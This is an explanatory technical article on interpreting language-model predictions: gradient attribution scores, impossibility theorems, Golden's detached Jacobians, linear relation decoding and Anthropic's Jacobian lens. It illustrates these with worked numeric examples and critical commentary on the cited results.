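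We can still use the derivative g to predict the effect of a swap. To first order, replacing x with x′ changes the output by g · (x′ − x). *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how much each token of an answer contributes to the score from a reward model. One backward pass replaces the N forward passes needed to substitute each of N tokens in turn. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) puts a mask token at one position, computes the gradient there, and uses a dot product to predict the effect of inserting any word.

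These predictions assume that the model is linear between the old embedding and the new one. Suppose two tokens have the one-dimensional embeddings 1 and −1, and the output is again tanh(3x). The derivative at 1 predicts that swapping the first token for the second will change the output by −0.06, but the actual change is −1.99. If a mask token has embedding 0, the derivative there predicts that replacing it with the token at 1 will raise the output by 3, about three times the actual increase. In a language model, the new token can also change the attention at every later position, so the error can extend beyond the token's own contribution.

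First-order predictions can be accurate for some fairly large changes. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) gradually shrank one token's residual-stream vector at a single layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The median change in the answer's log-probability was within about 10% of the prediction, though a median can hide large individual errors. The test covered eight solutions to school maths problems, and only the quarter of token and layer pairs with the largest effects. Shrinking a vector also changes the computation less than replacement does, because the next attention step normalises the vector and so receives almost the same input as before.

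### Testing the scores by deletion

Liu and colleagues tested the Scopes by setting the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They did this for the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and combined the three results into one number, where more negative is better. They tested six models on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. The task in LAMBADA is to predict the last word of a story passage, and in the IWSLT2017 translation data it is to predict the last word of an English translation from German. These are the results for the larger model in each family.

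| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.69 | −1.39 | −1.50 | −1.34 |
| Gradient times input | −1.12 | −1.39 | −1.70 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.16 | −1.34 | −1.78 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 | −1.55 | −1.78 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −1.41 | −1.81 | −1.20 |

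They then compared the best Scope with the best older method in each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The Scope did significantly better in ten, one comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did clearly better on Gemma-3 4B translation. In the ten combinations where the Scope did better, its margin ranged from about 0.03 to 0.16, while the gap between the best Scope and random deletion was between 0.6 and 1.5. All the methods found important tokens, and the choice among them usually mattered much less than using one of them instead of random deletion. The comparison slightly favours the Scopes, because they picked the best of three Scopes but the best of only two older methods, and used the same passages for picking and testing.

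For gradient times input and integrated gradients, Liu and colleagues scored each token by the length of the vector of products instead of the sum of its entries. This discards the sign and breaks the completeness of integrated gradients, so the test provides weaker evidence about the original version of that method.

Fisher and Temperature Scopes do not use the correct next token, but they usually matched or beat the methods that do. Liu and colleagues suggest that the likely predictions depend on the same words that shift the whole distribution. Alternatively, deleting up to a fifth of a passage may damage the prediction in general, so a method could score well by finding tokens that matter for any output.

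The results also depend on what replaces the deleted tokens. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with the embedding of a padding token instead of zeros. The ranking stayed the same on LLaMA and Qwen, but most of the differences between methods on Gemma disappeared. On LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B, integrated gradients scored −0.69 and Fisher Scope −1.67 with zeros, but they scored −0.81 and −0.80 with padding. Integrated gradients also lost its advantage on Gemma-3 4B translation. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that masking and replacement can give different results, so comparisons should use only one of them throughout.

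Softer tests keep each token with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. They rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of tokens. After this change, no method dominated on Llama and Mistral models when the test measured how well the high-scoring tokens preserved the prediction. Their own gradient-based method did well when the test removed those tokens instead.

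Other recent tests show where gradient scores are weak. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared integrated gradients with the measured effects of removing tokens in Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token, possibly because most tokens had small scores that noise could easily reorder, so the high scores may be more reliable than the ranking of the other tokens. In *DMDIntel* (2026), accuracy on a hate-speech dataset fell sharply when the tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients were masked. But a method can do well on this test by finding a few obvious words, and integrated gradients concentrated on explicit slurs and missed words whose importance depended on context.

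*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives to account for curvature, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) carries the answer's unembedding vector back through the model to the input. Both report that their method beats the gradient baselines. Several of these papers introduce a method and evaluate it with a test that favours it, so we can't combine their results into a reliable overall ranking. Deletion tests can also mislead, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017, because the prediction's score may fall simply because the altered input is unlike the model's training data. A separate check is to compare the attribution scores with those from a randomised model.

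### What the impossibility results prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether attribution scores can be used to infer how a model would respond to a small change in a feature. They considered methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

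They proved that if the class of possible models is rich enough, someone who sees only these scores can't reliably do better than guessing. For example, suppose someone uses the scores to test whether the output rises or falls with a feature. The test's worst-case accuracy on rising models and its worst-case accuracy on falling models add up to at most 100%, the same total as a coin flip.

A one-input example shows why. The functions x and 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives x = 1 a score of 1 in both cases. But their slopes at x = 1 are 1 and −1. With one input, completeness makes the score equal the change in output from the baseline, and that change does not determine the slope at the input. The proof extends this idea by changing a model far from the input to produce any desired score, while leaving its behaviour near the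 input the same.

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can identify sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, though it has no such guarantee for larger ones. The theorem also doesn't cover the Scopes, whose scores don't add up to a difference in output. It doesn't contradict the guarantee that integrated gradients divides a total difference among the inputs. The theorem concerns the worst case over many possible models, so the scores for a particular trained model could be informative if more is known about that model.

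In their experiments, though, integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing for networks trained on real data. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a local linear method called LIME sometimes did much better on five tabular datasets, but none of the methods did well on three image datasets. The experiments did not include language models.

Attribution is also harder when inputs are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features individually can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring groups of features can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Words are often informative only in combination, so scoring phrases may be more useful than scoring each token.

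Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. In one of their examples with ten continuous features, detecting a dependence with over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. Questions about text are often narrower. For example, one extra forward pass shows exactly what happens when we replace one particular word with another. Testing one replacement for every token in a 128-token prompt takes 128 passes, but testing every pair takes 8,128. Gradients can help choose which replacements to test, although gradients alone may miss saturated tokens.

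## Rewriting a single prediction as a linear map

Attribution scores reduce each token's influence on a prediction to one number. A matrix for each token keeps far more detail, and we can choose the matrices so that multiplying each one by its token's embedding and summing the results gives the model's output. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) computes such matrices, which it calls detached Jacobians, for open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

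### Networks that are linear in pieces

The method extends a property of ReLU networks. A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If the layers have no biases (added constants), the output of a three-layer network is

f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Small changes to x usually leave the same units active. Within the region where they do, the whole network is one fixed matrix, and that matrix is its Jacobian J. So f(x) = Jx, whereas for most networks the Jacobian predicts only changes in the output.

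For example, take f(x) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂). At (2, 1) both units are active, the Jacobian is (3, 1), and multiplying it by the input gives the correct output, 7. The same Jacobian also gives the correct output, 10, at (3, 1). At (1, 2) the first unit is off, so the Jacobian changes to (2, 2), which gives the correct output, 6. The old Jacobian would give 5.

If a network has biases, each region's map also includes a constant, so Jx alone does not equal the output. Golden credits Mohan and colleagues (2019) with using the bias-free property to interpret image denoisers, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2023) with applying it to diffusion models.

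### Holding factors constant in a transformer

A transformer has no regions of this kind, because its attention weights, normalisation divisors and activation functions change smoothly with the input. But we can write each step as A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Golden runs the model on a prompt, stops the gradient through every A(x), and differentiates only with respect to the remaining x.

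The SiLU activation function, also called Swish, shows how this works for a single number. It multiplies x by a gate between 0 and 1:

SiLU(x) = x · sigmoid(x).

At x = 2 the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. If we hold the gate constant, the derivative is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives the output exactly. The true derivative is 1.091, because raising x also increases the gate. Multiplying the true derivative by 2 gives 2.18, which is too large.

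Golden also holds the normalisation divisors and the attention weights constant. Many models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU, which multiplies the SiLU of one linear function of x by a second linear function of x. In these MLPs, he holds the whole SiLU factor constant and differentiates only the second function.

Every step is then linear, so the whole model is linear too. For a prompt with embeddings x₀ to x_k, the output vector y is

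y = J⁺₀x₀ + J⁺₁x₁ + … + J⁺ₖxₖ,

where J⁺ᵢ is the detached Jacobian for token i. Each matrix adds up every route from that token's position to the last one. For Llama 3.2 3B, which has a width of 3,072, an eight-token prompt gives eight matrices with about 75 million entries in total.

The ordinary Jacobians do not add up to the output in this way. Multiplying each Jacobian by its embedding and summing gives the rate at which the output changes as we scale all the embeddings by the same factor. Just after the final normalisation, before the learned scale factors, the output's length is essentially fixed. Its rate of change is therefore at right angles to it, so the sum cannot reconstruct the output.

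### How well the matrices reproduce the output

Golden's main example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The detached Jacobians reproduced the output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic, while the ordinary Jacobians had a much larger error. He reports the reconstruction for Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, and for versions of Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a DeepSeek distillation.

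This accuracy confirms that the code holds the right factors constant, but not that the matrices explain the prediction. For any input x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² also turns x into y exactly, and we can write it down without knowing anything about the network. The detached Jacobians are more informative because they come from the model's own weights, attention patterns and gates, but their value for interpretation depends on what they contain.

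### What the singular vectors contain

Golden computed the singular value decomposition of each token's matrix. To decode an output direction, he multiplied it by the unembedding and listed the highest-scoring tokens. For an input direction, he listed the tokens whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity to it.

Llama 3.2 3B continued the Marin prompt with "most". The leading output directions decoded to plausible next words, including "most" and "first". The input directions decoded to variants of words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to some tokens with no clear connection to the prompt. The input and output directions are similar in image denoisers, but they differed substantially here, as we might expect when the input is a prompt word and the output is a prediction.

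A few directions dominated the spectra. Golden measured this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A stable rank of 1.01 means all the other squared singular values add up to 1% of the largest.

Golden concludes that a few singular vectors can approximate the entire computation. The spectrum alone does not establish this, because a direction's contribution also depends on how much of the embedding lies along it. For example, a matrix with gains of 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01. If the embedding has a component of 0.05 along the first input direction and 0.9 along the second, their contributions to the output are 0.5 and 0.9, so the direction with the smaller gain contributes more. One could test the claim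 directly by rebuilding the output from only the top few directions and checking whether the predicted token stays the same.

Golden also compared the decoded words for the 100 phrases in the same two models. For 21 phrases, the leading directions in both models decoded to similar common continuations, such as "the" and "a" after "To see". For 38 phrases, Qwen's weaker directions decoded to related words in other languages, mostly Chinese. These included the Chinese words for bicycle, vase and window for "The broken". For 33 phrases, Qwen had a direction that decoded mainly to word fragments such as "ing".

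Golden interprets the foreign words as evidence that Qwen uses a single set of concepts across languages. The decoded lists are consistent with that, but one direction may also decode to related words in different languages because their unembedding vectors are similar. The counts also depend on a judgement about which lists fit each description.

### The prediction layer by layer

The same method works for the output of any layer, or for an attention or MLP block alone. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the top two singular vectors began at layer 11 to approach those of the final layer. The leading vectors did not decode to readable words until later layers.

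For a Qwen 3 model that continued the prompt with "only", readable words were common by layer 25. At that layer, the leading output direction for the first token decoded to "largest", "most" and "first", and by layer 33 "only" topped the list. Golden describes a progression from general bridge words to structural terms, coastal terms and places with notable bridges. This reading of the place names is doubtful because one of the last lists was "Kuwait", "Nile", "Edmonton", "Saskatchewan" and "Tulsa". The published paper labels this model Qwen 3 14B, but an earlier version gives the same word lists for Qwen 3 8B, so at least one label appears to be wrong.

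The stable rank of the map from the embeddings to each layer fell steadily with depth. When Golden measured each layer's map separately, the stable rank had a large peak near the end of the model. The decline in the cumulative map is hard to interpret without a comparison, because multiplying many random matrices also tends to make one singular value dominate. Repeating the measurement on an untrained model would show how much of the decline comes from training.

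### Using the matrices for steering

Golden also tested whether the matrices from one prompt could change the model's response to another. He computed them at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", which the models continue with "Bridge", and applied them to the embeddings x of a new prompt. He then mixed the result with the new prompt's own activation f(x) at that layer:

steered activation = λ f(x) + (1 − λ) J⁺x.

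Here J⁺x stands for the sum over tokens, and λ sets how much of the original activation remains. The later layers then run as usual. Golden calls the results a pilot and gives one example for each of three models.

| Model and layer | Prompt | Steered continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, layer 24 | A painting of the… | The Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | Going to Arizona to see the… | The Grand Canyon, by a trail named after the Golden Gate Bridge |
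| Gemma 3 12B, layer 33 | Went to New York to see the… | A Broadway show named after the Golden Gate Bridge |

Golden takes these examples as evidence that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic representations. They do show that the matrices contain information about the bridge that later layers can use. But if one singular value dominates a matrix, the matrix turns almost any embedding into a multiple of the same output direction. Applying it would then be much like adding a fixed vector, the usual way to steer a model. Comparing the two methods over many prompts would show whether the matrix has any advantage.

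### Why the map does not predict changes

As with an attention head, the full derivative of any step A(x)x is A(x) plus a term for how A(x) changes with x. The detached Jacobian keeps only A(x). In a bias-free ReLU network, the other term is zero within a region, so the detached and ordinary Jacobians are the same. In a transformer, that term is generally not zero, and omitting it causes an error even for very small input changes.

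If we raise the input of SiLU from 2 to 2.1, the output rises by 0.1093. The true derivative gives an estimate of 0.1091, but the held gate gives 0.0881, about 19% too low. With a step ten times smaller, the true derivative becomes more accurate, but the held-gate estimate is still about 19% too low. The held gate can even give the wrong sign. At x = −2, it gives a slope of 0.119, but the true slope is −0.091.

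*Sessa* (2026), a paper on sequence-model architectures, derives upper bounds for both parts of attention's derivative. If attention is spread widely and the weights are not too sensitive to the input, both bounds shrink in inverse proportion to the number of positions, so they give no reason to expect the missing term to become negligible in long prompts.

The matrices also change with the prompt. Golden writes that the detached Jacobian will be "extremely different" even a short distance from the original embeddings, though he does not measure how quickly it changes. He argues that this matters less for language models because real inputs are always tokens from a fixed vocabulary. But replacing one token can change every token's matrix, so one prompt's matrices cannot reliably predict the effect of editing that prompt.

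An earlier version of the paper called the models "locally linear" and said the matrices completely describe the forward computation. The published version calls the map "pointwise" linear, which is more accurate because the map is valid only at the exact input. Its conclusion also says the analysis covers a limited range of examples.

### What the matrices can still show

The detached Jacobians show exactly how each input position contributes to the output when the attention weights, divisors and gates are held at the values the prompt produced. If w is a token's unembedding vector and y is the final normalised vector, that token's logit wᵀy is the sum of wᵀJ⁺ᵢxᵢ over the positions i in the prompt. Each term is a signed score for one position, equal to gradient times input with stopped gradients. Attribution graphs use a similar approach to trace connections between learned features.

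The account doesn't credit a token for setting the factors that we hold constant. Suppose part of a gated MLP computes SiLU(x₁) · x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, so its output is 5.28. Holding SiLU(x₁) constant, as Golden does, gives the row (0, 1.762) and credits the whole output to x₂. We could instead hold the sigmoid and x₂ constant, which gives the row (2.642, 0) and credits the whole output to x₁. Both rows reproduce the output exactly, so we can't use exactness to decide which split is right.

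For the same reason, a token's matrix also depends on other tokens in the prompt. In the Marin prompt, the first position cannot attend to "bridge", yet the first token's matrix decodes to words about bridges because its contribution passes through the last position, where "bridge" can affect the gates and attention weights. To test whether the prediction depends on a direction in one of these matrices, we need to change the activation along that direction and rerun the model with nothing held constant.

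Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the method needs no training, but we have to compute new matrices for every prompt. Golden reports that this takes about 10 seconds for eight tokens with Llama 3.2 3B on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. He also implemented the Lanczos method, which is related to power iteration. With Gemma 3 4B, it found the top 16 directions per token for prompts of up to 100 tokens. For prompts of just over 400 tokens, an 80 GB GPU could compute only the top direction for each token. Golden proposes running the analysis over many predictions in a dataset to look for patterns that recur across contexts.

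## Averaging Jacobians to find what an activation tends to make a model say

Averaging the Jacobians from many prompts removes much of what is specific to each prompt and leaves a matrix that describes how an internal state usually affects the model's output. Researchers first averaged Jacobians to study one kind of fact at a time, such as which instrument a musician plays. They later averaged over ordinary text to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say.

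### A linear map for one relation

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) studied how models retrieve facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". This fact links a subject (Miles Davis) to an object (trumpet) through a relation (plays the instrument). Let s be the residual stream at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and let o be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object's first token. The later layers compute o from s and the rest of the prompt, which we write as o = F(s).

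Hernandez and colleagues asked whether one matrix and one constant vector could replace F for every subject of a relation. They took eight subjects with their objects and computed the Jacobian Jᵢ of F for each, using the other seven pairs as examples at the start of the prompt. The first-order approximation around subject i is F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ). Averaging the eight approximations gives Ws + b, where

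W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ.

This average is a sound estimate if the errors of the linear map, and their derivatives, average to zero over subjects. In practice, W underestimated how much o changes from one subject to another. For four relations, the true rate of change along the line between two subjects was 2.5 to 4.3 times what W predicted. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiplied W by a constant:

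predicted o = βWs + b.

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which this map and the full model choose the same first token. The test used only subjects for which the full model answered correctly. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, setting β to 2.25 instead of 1 raised average faithfulness from 43% to 59%. Setting β to zero makes the map predict the same object for every subject, which gave a faithfulness of 17%.

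The dataset had 47 relations and about 10,000 facts. Faithfulness in GPT-J exceeded 60% for almost half the relations. The map did better than decoding s directly with the unembedding, adding a constant vector to s, or fitting a regression to eight examples. It also did better than a map computed from the subject's embedding, which suggests that the early layers add information about the subject that the later layers use.

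A second test ran the map backwards. To change "trumpet" to "guitar", Hernandez and colleagues took the final vector o′ of a guitarist and computed the change to s that should produce it:

Δs = W†(o′ − o).

W† is an approximate inverse that uses only the largest singular values, because inverting the small ones would amplify noise. After they added Δs to s and reran the model, the new object became the top prediction in 81% of cases on average. They picked the layer and the number of singular values that worked best for each relation, so this figure is probably a little high.

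The map can also reveal a fact that the model does not state. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then asked for it a third time. GPT-J almost always repeated the false answer. When they applied the map to the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first for 54% of 11,891 prompts, compared with 2% for the model's own output.

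### Why some relations fail

No linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness for the relation between a company and its CEO, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies. Most of the relations with the lowest faithfulness had names of people or companies as their objects. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible objects for the model to encode them linearly at one layer.

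*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* attributes much of the difference in faithfulness between relations to how readily a subject evokes the answer. In OLMo 3 7B, faithfulness was 87.5% for capital cities and 7.5% for people's fathers. Countries readily evoke their capitals, but few people are known for their fathers. The paper averages Jacobians over prompts of the form "[subject] is known for", which mention no relation, and records how highly the resulting readout ranks the model's answer to each question. Across 28 relations, these ranks predicted faithfulness with a rank correlation of 0.74. The predicted faithfulness was too high for relations with hundreds of possible answers and too low for those with only a few, such as the gender of a name.

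The scoring rule also distorts the results because it compares only first tokens. Asked which university a person attended, the model answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could score well without distinguishing between universities. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) likewise warns that faithfulness scores can be too high when the model and the map both repeat a default answer.

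A low score doesn't prove the information is absent or nonlinearly encoded. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more examples per relation, predicted the answer's output embedding instead of the final hidden state, and found linearly decodable attributes in all five models it tested. However, a map fitted to data can pick up information the model never uses. This is less of a concern with a map computed from the model's derivatives.

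Even a faithful map may not be specific to its relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract broad properties. For example, the maps from a capital to its country and from a dish to its country both extract something like "country of X".

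The constant b seems to carry much of the information about which question the prompt asks. The OLMo study tested this with 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The capital-city map gave the correct capital for 12 of them. It still gave 12 correct capitals when its subject term βWs was replaced with the one from the largest-city map, but b alone gave none. If W mostly carries what the subject evokes, we can drop b and average over many kinds of text to get a general readout.

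### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic took this step in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, their Jacobian lens uses the matrix

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t],

where h_t is the layer's residual stream at source position t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer residual stream at a target position t′. The average E runs over prompts, source positions, and all targets from the source position onwards. It includes later targets because a state can prepare a word that the model says only several tokens later.

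| | Relation map | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 8 prompts that express one relation | 1,000 passages of ordinary text |
| Source | Last token of the subject | Every position |
| Target | The position that predicts the object | The source position and every later one |
| Constant term | Yes | No |

The published pseudocode runs one backward pass per output coordinate, starting from every target position at once. It averages the gradients over the source positions, then averages the resulting matrices over all prompts.

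Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles the data used for pretraining.

Each backward pass adds up the effects on all targets, while the formula averages them. For prompts of equal length, this only multiplies the matrix by a constant. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and A, B and C are the Jacobians from position 1 to itself, from position 1 to position 2, and from position 2 to itself. The formula gives (A + B + C)/3, but the code divides the sum by the number of sources, giving (A + B + C)/2. A prompt with T tokens has T(T + 1)/2 source-target pairs, so the code's matrix is (T + 1)/2 times as large as the formula's. For 128 tokens, the factor is 64.5. The readout normalises its input, so this factor does not affect the readout.

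The equivalence fails if the prompts differ in length, because the code then gives more weight to long prompts. It also fails if we average over targets separately for each source. In the two-token example, that would give A/4 + B/4 + C/2, which is a different matrix.

Only 128 of the 8,256 pairs in a 128-token prompt have the same source and target, so nearly all the terms in the average describe effects on later tokens, although many of those effects may be small.

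### From an activation to a list of words

To read an activation h, we multiply it by J and then treat the result as if it were the final residual stream:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh)).

Here norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding. Sorting the scores gives a list of tokens. Each token also has a direction of its own in the layer, its J-lens vector. If u is the token's unembedding vector, with the learned parts of the normalisation folded in, the J-lens vector is

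v = Jᵀu.

The token's score is v · h divided by the normalisation factor. All tokens share this factor, so we can rank them by v · h alone.

The average of the two Jacobians from the two-input network has rows (2, 0) and (2, 3). If tokens A and B have unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their J-lens vectors are (2, 0) and (2, 3). For the activation (1, 1), the scores are 2 and 5, so B ranks first. If we applied the unembedding directly to the activation, both tokens would score 1.

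A J-lens vector v is also the best direction for raising its token's logit, on average and to first order. In context i, a small step Δ changes the logit by uᵀJᵢΔ, if we hold the final normalisation factor constant. The average change over contexts is uᵀJΔ = v · Δ. Among steps of equal length, this is largest when Δ points along v. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* gives the same argument. Averaging the Jacobians and then multiplying by u gives the same vector as averaging the gradients of the token's logit.

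A high readout score means that the activation has a large component along a direction that usually promotes the token. The token may still be unlikely to come next in this prompt. A Jacobian predicts the effect of a small change, but the readout multiplies it by the whole activation and leaves out the constant term needed to forecast the next token.

### The J-space

A model usually has far more vocabulary tokens than residual-stream dimensions, so its J-lens vectors can span the whole residual stream. We can then write any activation as a weighted sum of these vectors in many ways. For example, given the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), we can write (2, 2) as twice the third vector or as twice the first plus twice the second.

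Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all activations that are a sum of at most k J-lens vectors with non-negative coefficients, where k is usually no more than 25. In the example, the J-space is three rays from the origin when k = 1, and the whole quarter of the plane between the two axes when k = 2. In general, it is a union of many cones. Despite its name, the J-space is not a vector space, because adding two of its members can produce a point outside it.

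To find the J-space component of an activation, Gurnee and colleagues use an algorithm called gradient pursuit. It starts with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to explain, and repeats three steps:

1. Select the J-lens vector with the largest positive dot product with the residual.
2. Adjust the coefficients of all the selected vectors in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, keeping them non-negative.
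3. Subtract the new sum from the activation to get the new residual.

Suppose the J-lens vector for "soccer" is (1, 0, 0), the one for "rugby" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (4.6, 0.8, 2). The first round selects "soccer" with a coefficient of 4.6 and leaves the residual (0, 0.8, 2). The next round selects "rugby", and further adjustments bring the coefficients close to 4 and 1. The two vectors cannot reproduce the remainder, (0, 0, 2), so it lies outside the J-space component. The activation's dot products with the two vectors are 4.6 and 3.4, and the second overstates the amount of "rugby" because the vectors overlap.

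*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, describes the comparison with random directions that led to the limit of 25. Gurnee and colleagues kept adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction by less than a random direction of the same size would. In the middle layers, the median number of vectors levelled off at around 25. The J-space component accounted for at most about 10% of the variance of the activations. This share does not measure the component's effect on the model's behaviour, which has to be tested by changing the component.

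### Exchanging two concepts

The simplest experiment adds a multiple of a J-lens vector to the activation, or removes the activation's component along it. Gurnee and colleagues also exchange one concept for another. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors v₁ and v₂, and let V† be its pseudoinverse. The coordinates

c = V†h

are the two amounts that best reproduce h from v₁ and v₂. The swap exchanges them:

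h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ reverses the order of the two entries. In the example, c is (4, 1) and σ(c) is (1, 4). The new activation is

(4.6, 0.8, 2) − 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.4, 3.2, 2).

The third entry stays the same because both vectors are zero there. The dot product with the "soccer" vector falls from 4.6 to 3.4, and the dot product with the "rugby" vector rises from 3.4 to 4.6. The swap is exact because both vectors have length 1.

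We can also write the change as (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁). The swap does nothing if the activation contains the two concepts in equal amounts, and it has little effect if the first concept is barely active. Gurnee and colleagues report that in most of the swaps that failed to redirect an answer, the first concept was barely active. They sometimes multiply the change by a factor α to make it stronger. The formula and the pseudocode differ by a constant factor, which has no effect on a swap but does change how far a given multiple of a J-lens vector moves the activation.

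### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens and the tuned lens are older readouts that differ from the J-lens in the map they apply before the unembedding. The logit lens applies no map, which is the same as setting J to the identity. The tuned lens applies a matrix and a constant vector for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, favours certain tokens, and fails entirely on models such as BLOOM and OPT.

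*J-Space* gives an example with Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue correctly, the model has to identify the animal as a spider. "Spiders" appeared in the J-lens readout at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed words such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers, and "spider" only after layer 26.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts of this kind. The sets covered multi-step questions, word associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and typing errors. Each concept was a single token that appeared neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output. At one chosen position in each prompt, they checked whether the concept was among each lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results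 for many values of k into one score.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and associations, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in the association and poetry sets. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so training a lens to predict that token did little to make it show the concept.

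On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output distribution (measured by KL divergence) about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. In models of three sizes, swaps along J-lens directions also changed the top answer to the expected one more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions.

The lenses ranked differently at predicting the next token. The tuned lens was the most accurate at every layer. The J-lens was the least accurate, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network.

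| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map before the unembedding | None | Trained to match the final prediction | Average Jacobian |
| Finding intermediate concepts | Second | Third | First |
| Effect of removing the concept's direction, multi-step questions | About half that of the J-lens | About half that of the J-lens | Largest |
| Predicting the next token | Second in most layers | First | Third in most layers |

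Gurnee and colleagues consider the last result an advantage, because the directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that best exposed the intermediate steps. This is reasonable if we want to study those steps, but which lens looks best then depends on the test. The six sets contain only concepts that differ from the output, and the tuned lens's training objective is least helpful for finding those.

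The differences between the three lenses also change with depth. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity and its advantage came almost entirely from its constant vector, so its predictions depended little on the activation. Between about 38% and 58% of the depth, the J-lens began to show intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly missed. The J-lens and logit lens then became more alike, and in the final layers all three lenses showed the next token.

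The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens seems to vary between models. In one example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, a looped model described kicking a ball without naming the sport. At layer 42, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation. In Huginn, another looped model, the logit lens already showed the right word throughout, and the J-lens mainly increased that word's score. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, averaged Jacobians predicted faithfulness better than the logit lens in five of seven models, but the logit lens did better in GPT-J and Qwen3 8B. Those Jacobians came from "is known for" prompts, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about the J-lens.

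The logit lens needs no fitting, and Gurnee and colleagues still found it very useful in later layers. Some open models already have fitted J-lenses. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced lenses for 12 models on the website Neuronpedia, including versions of Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS.
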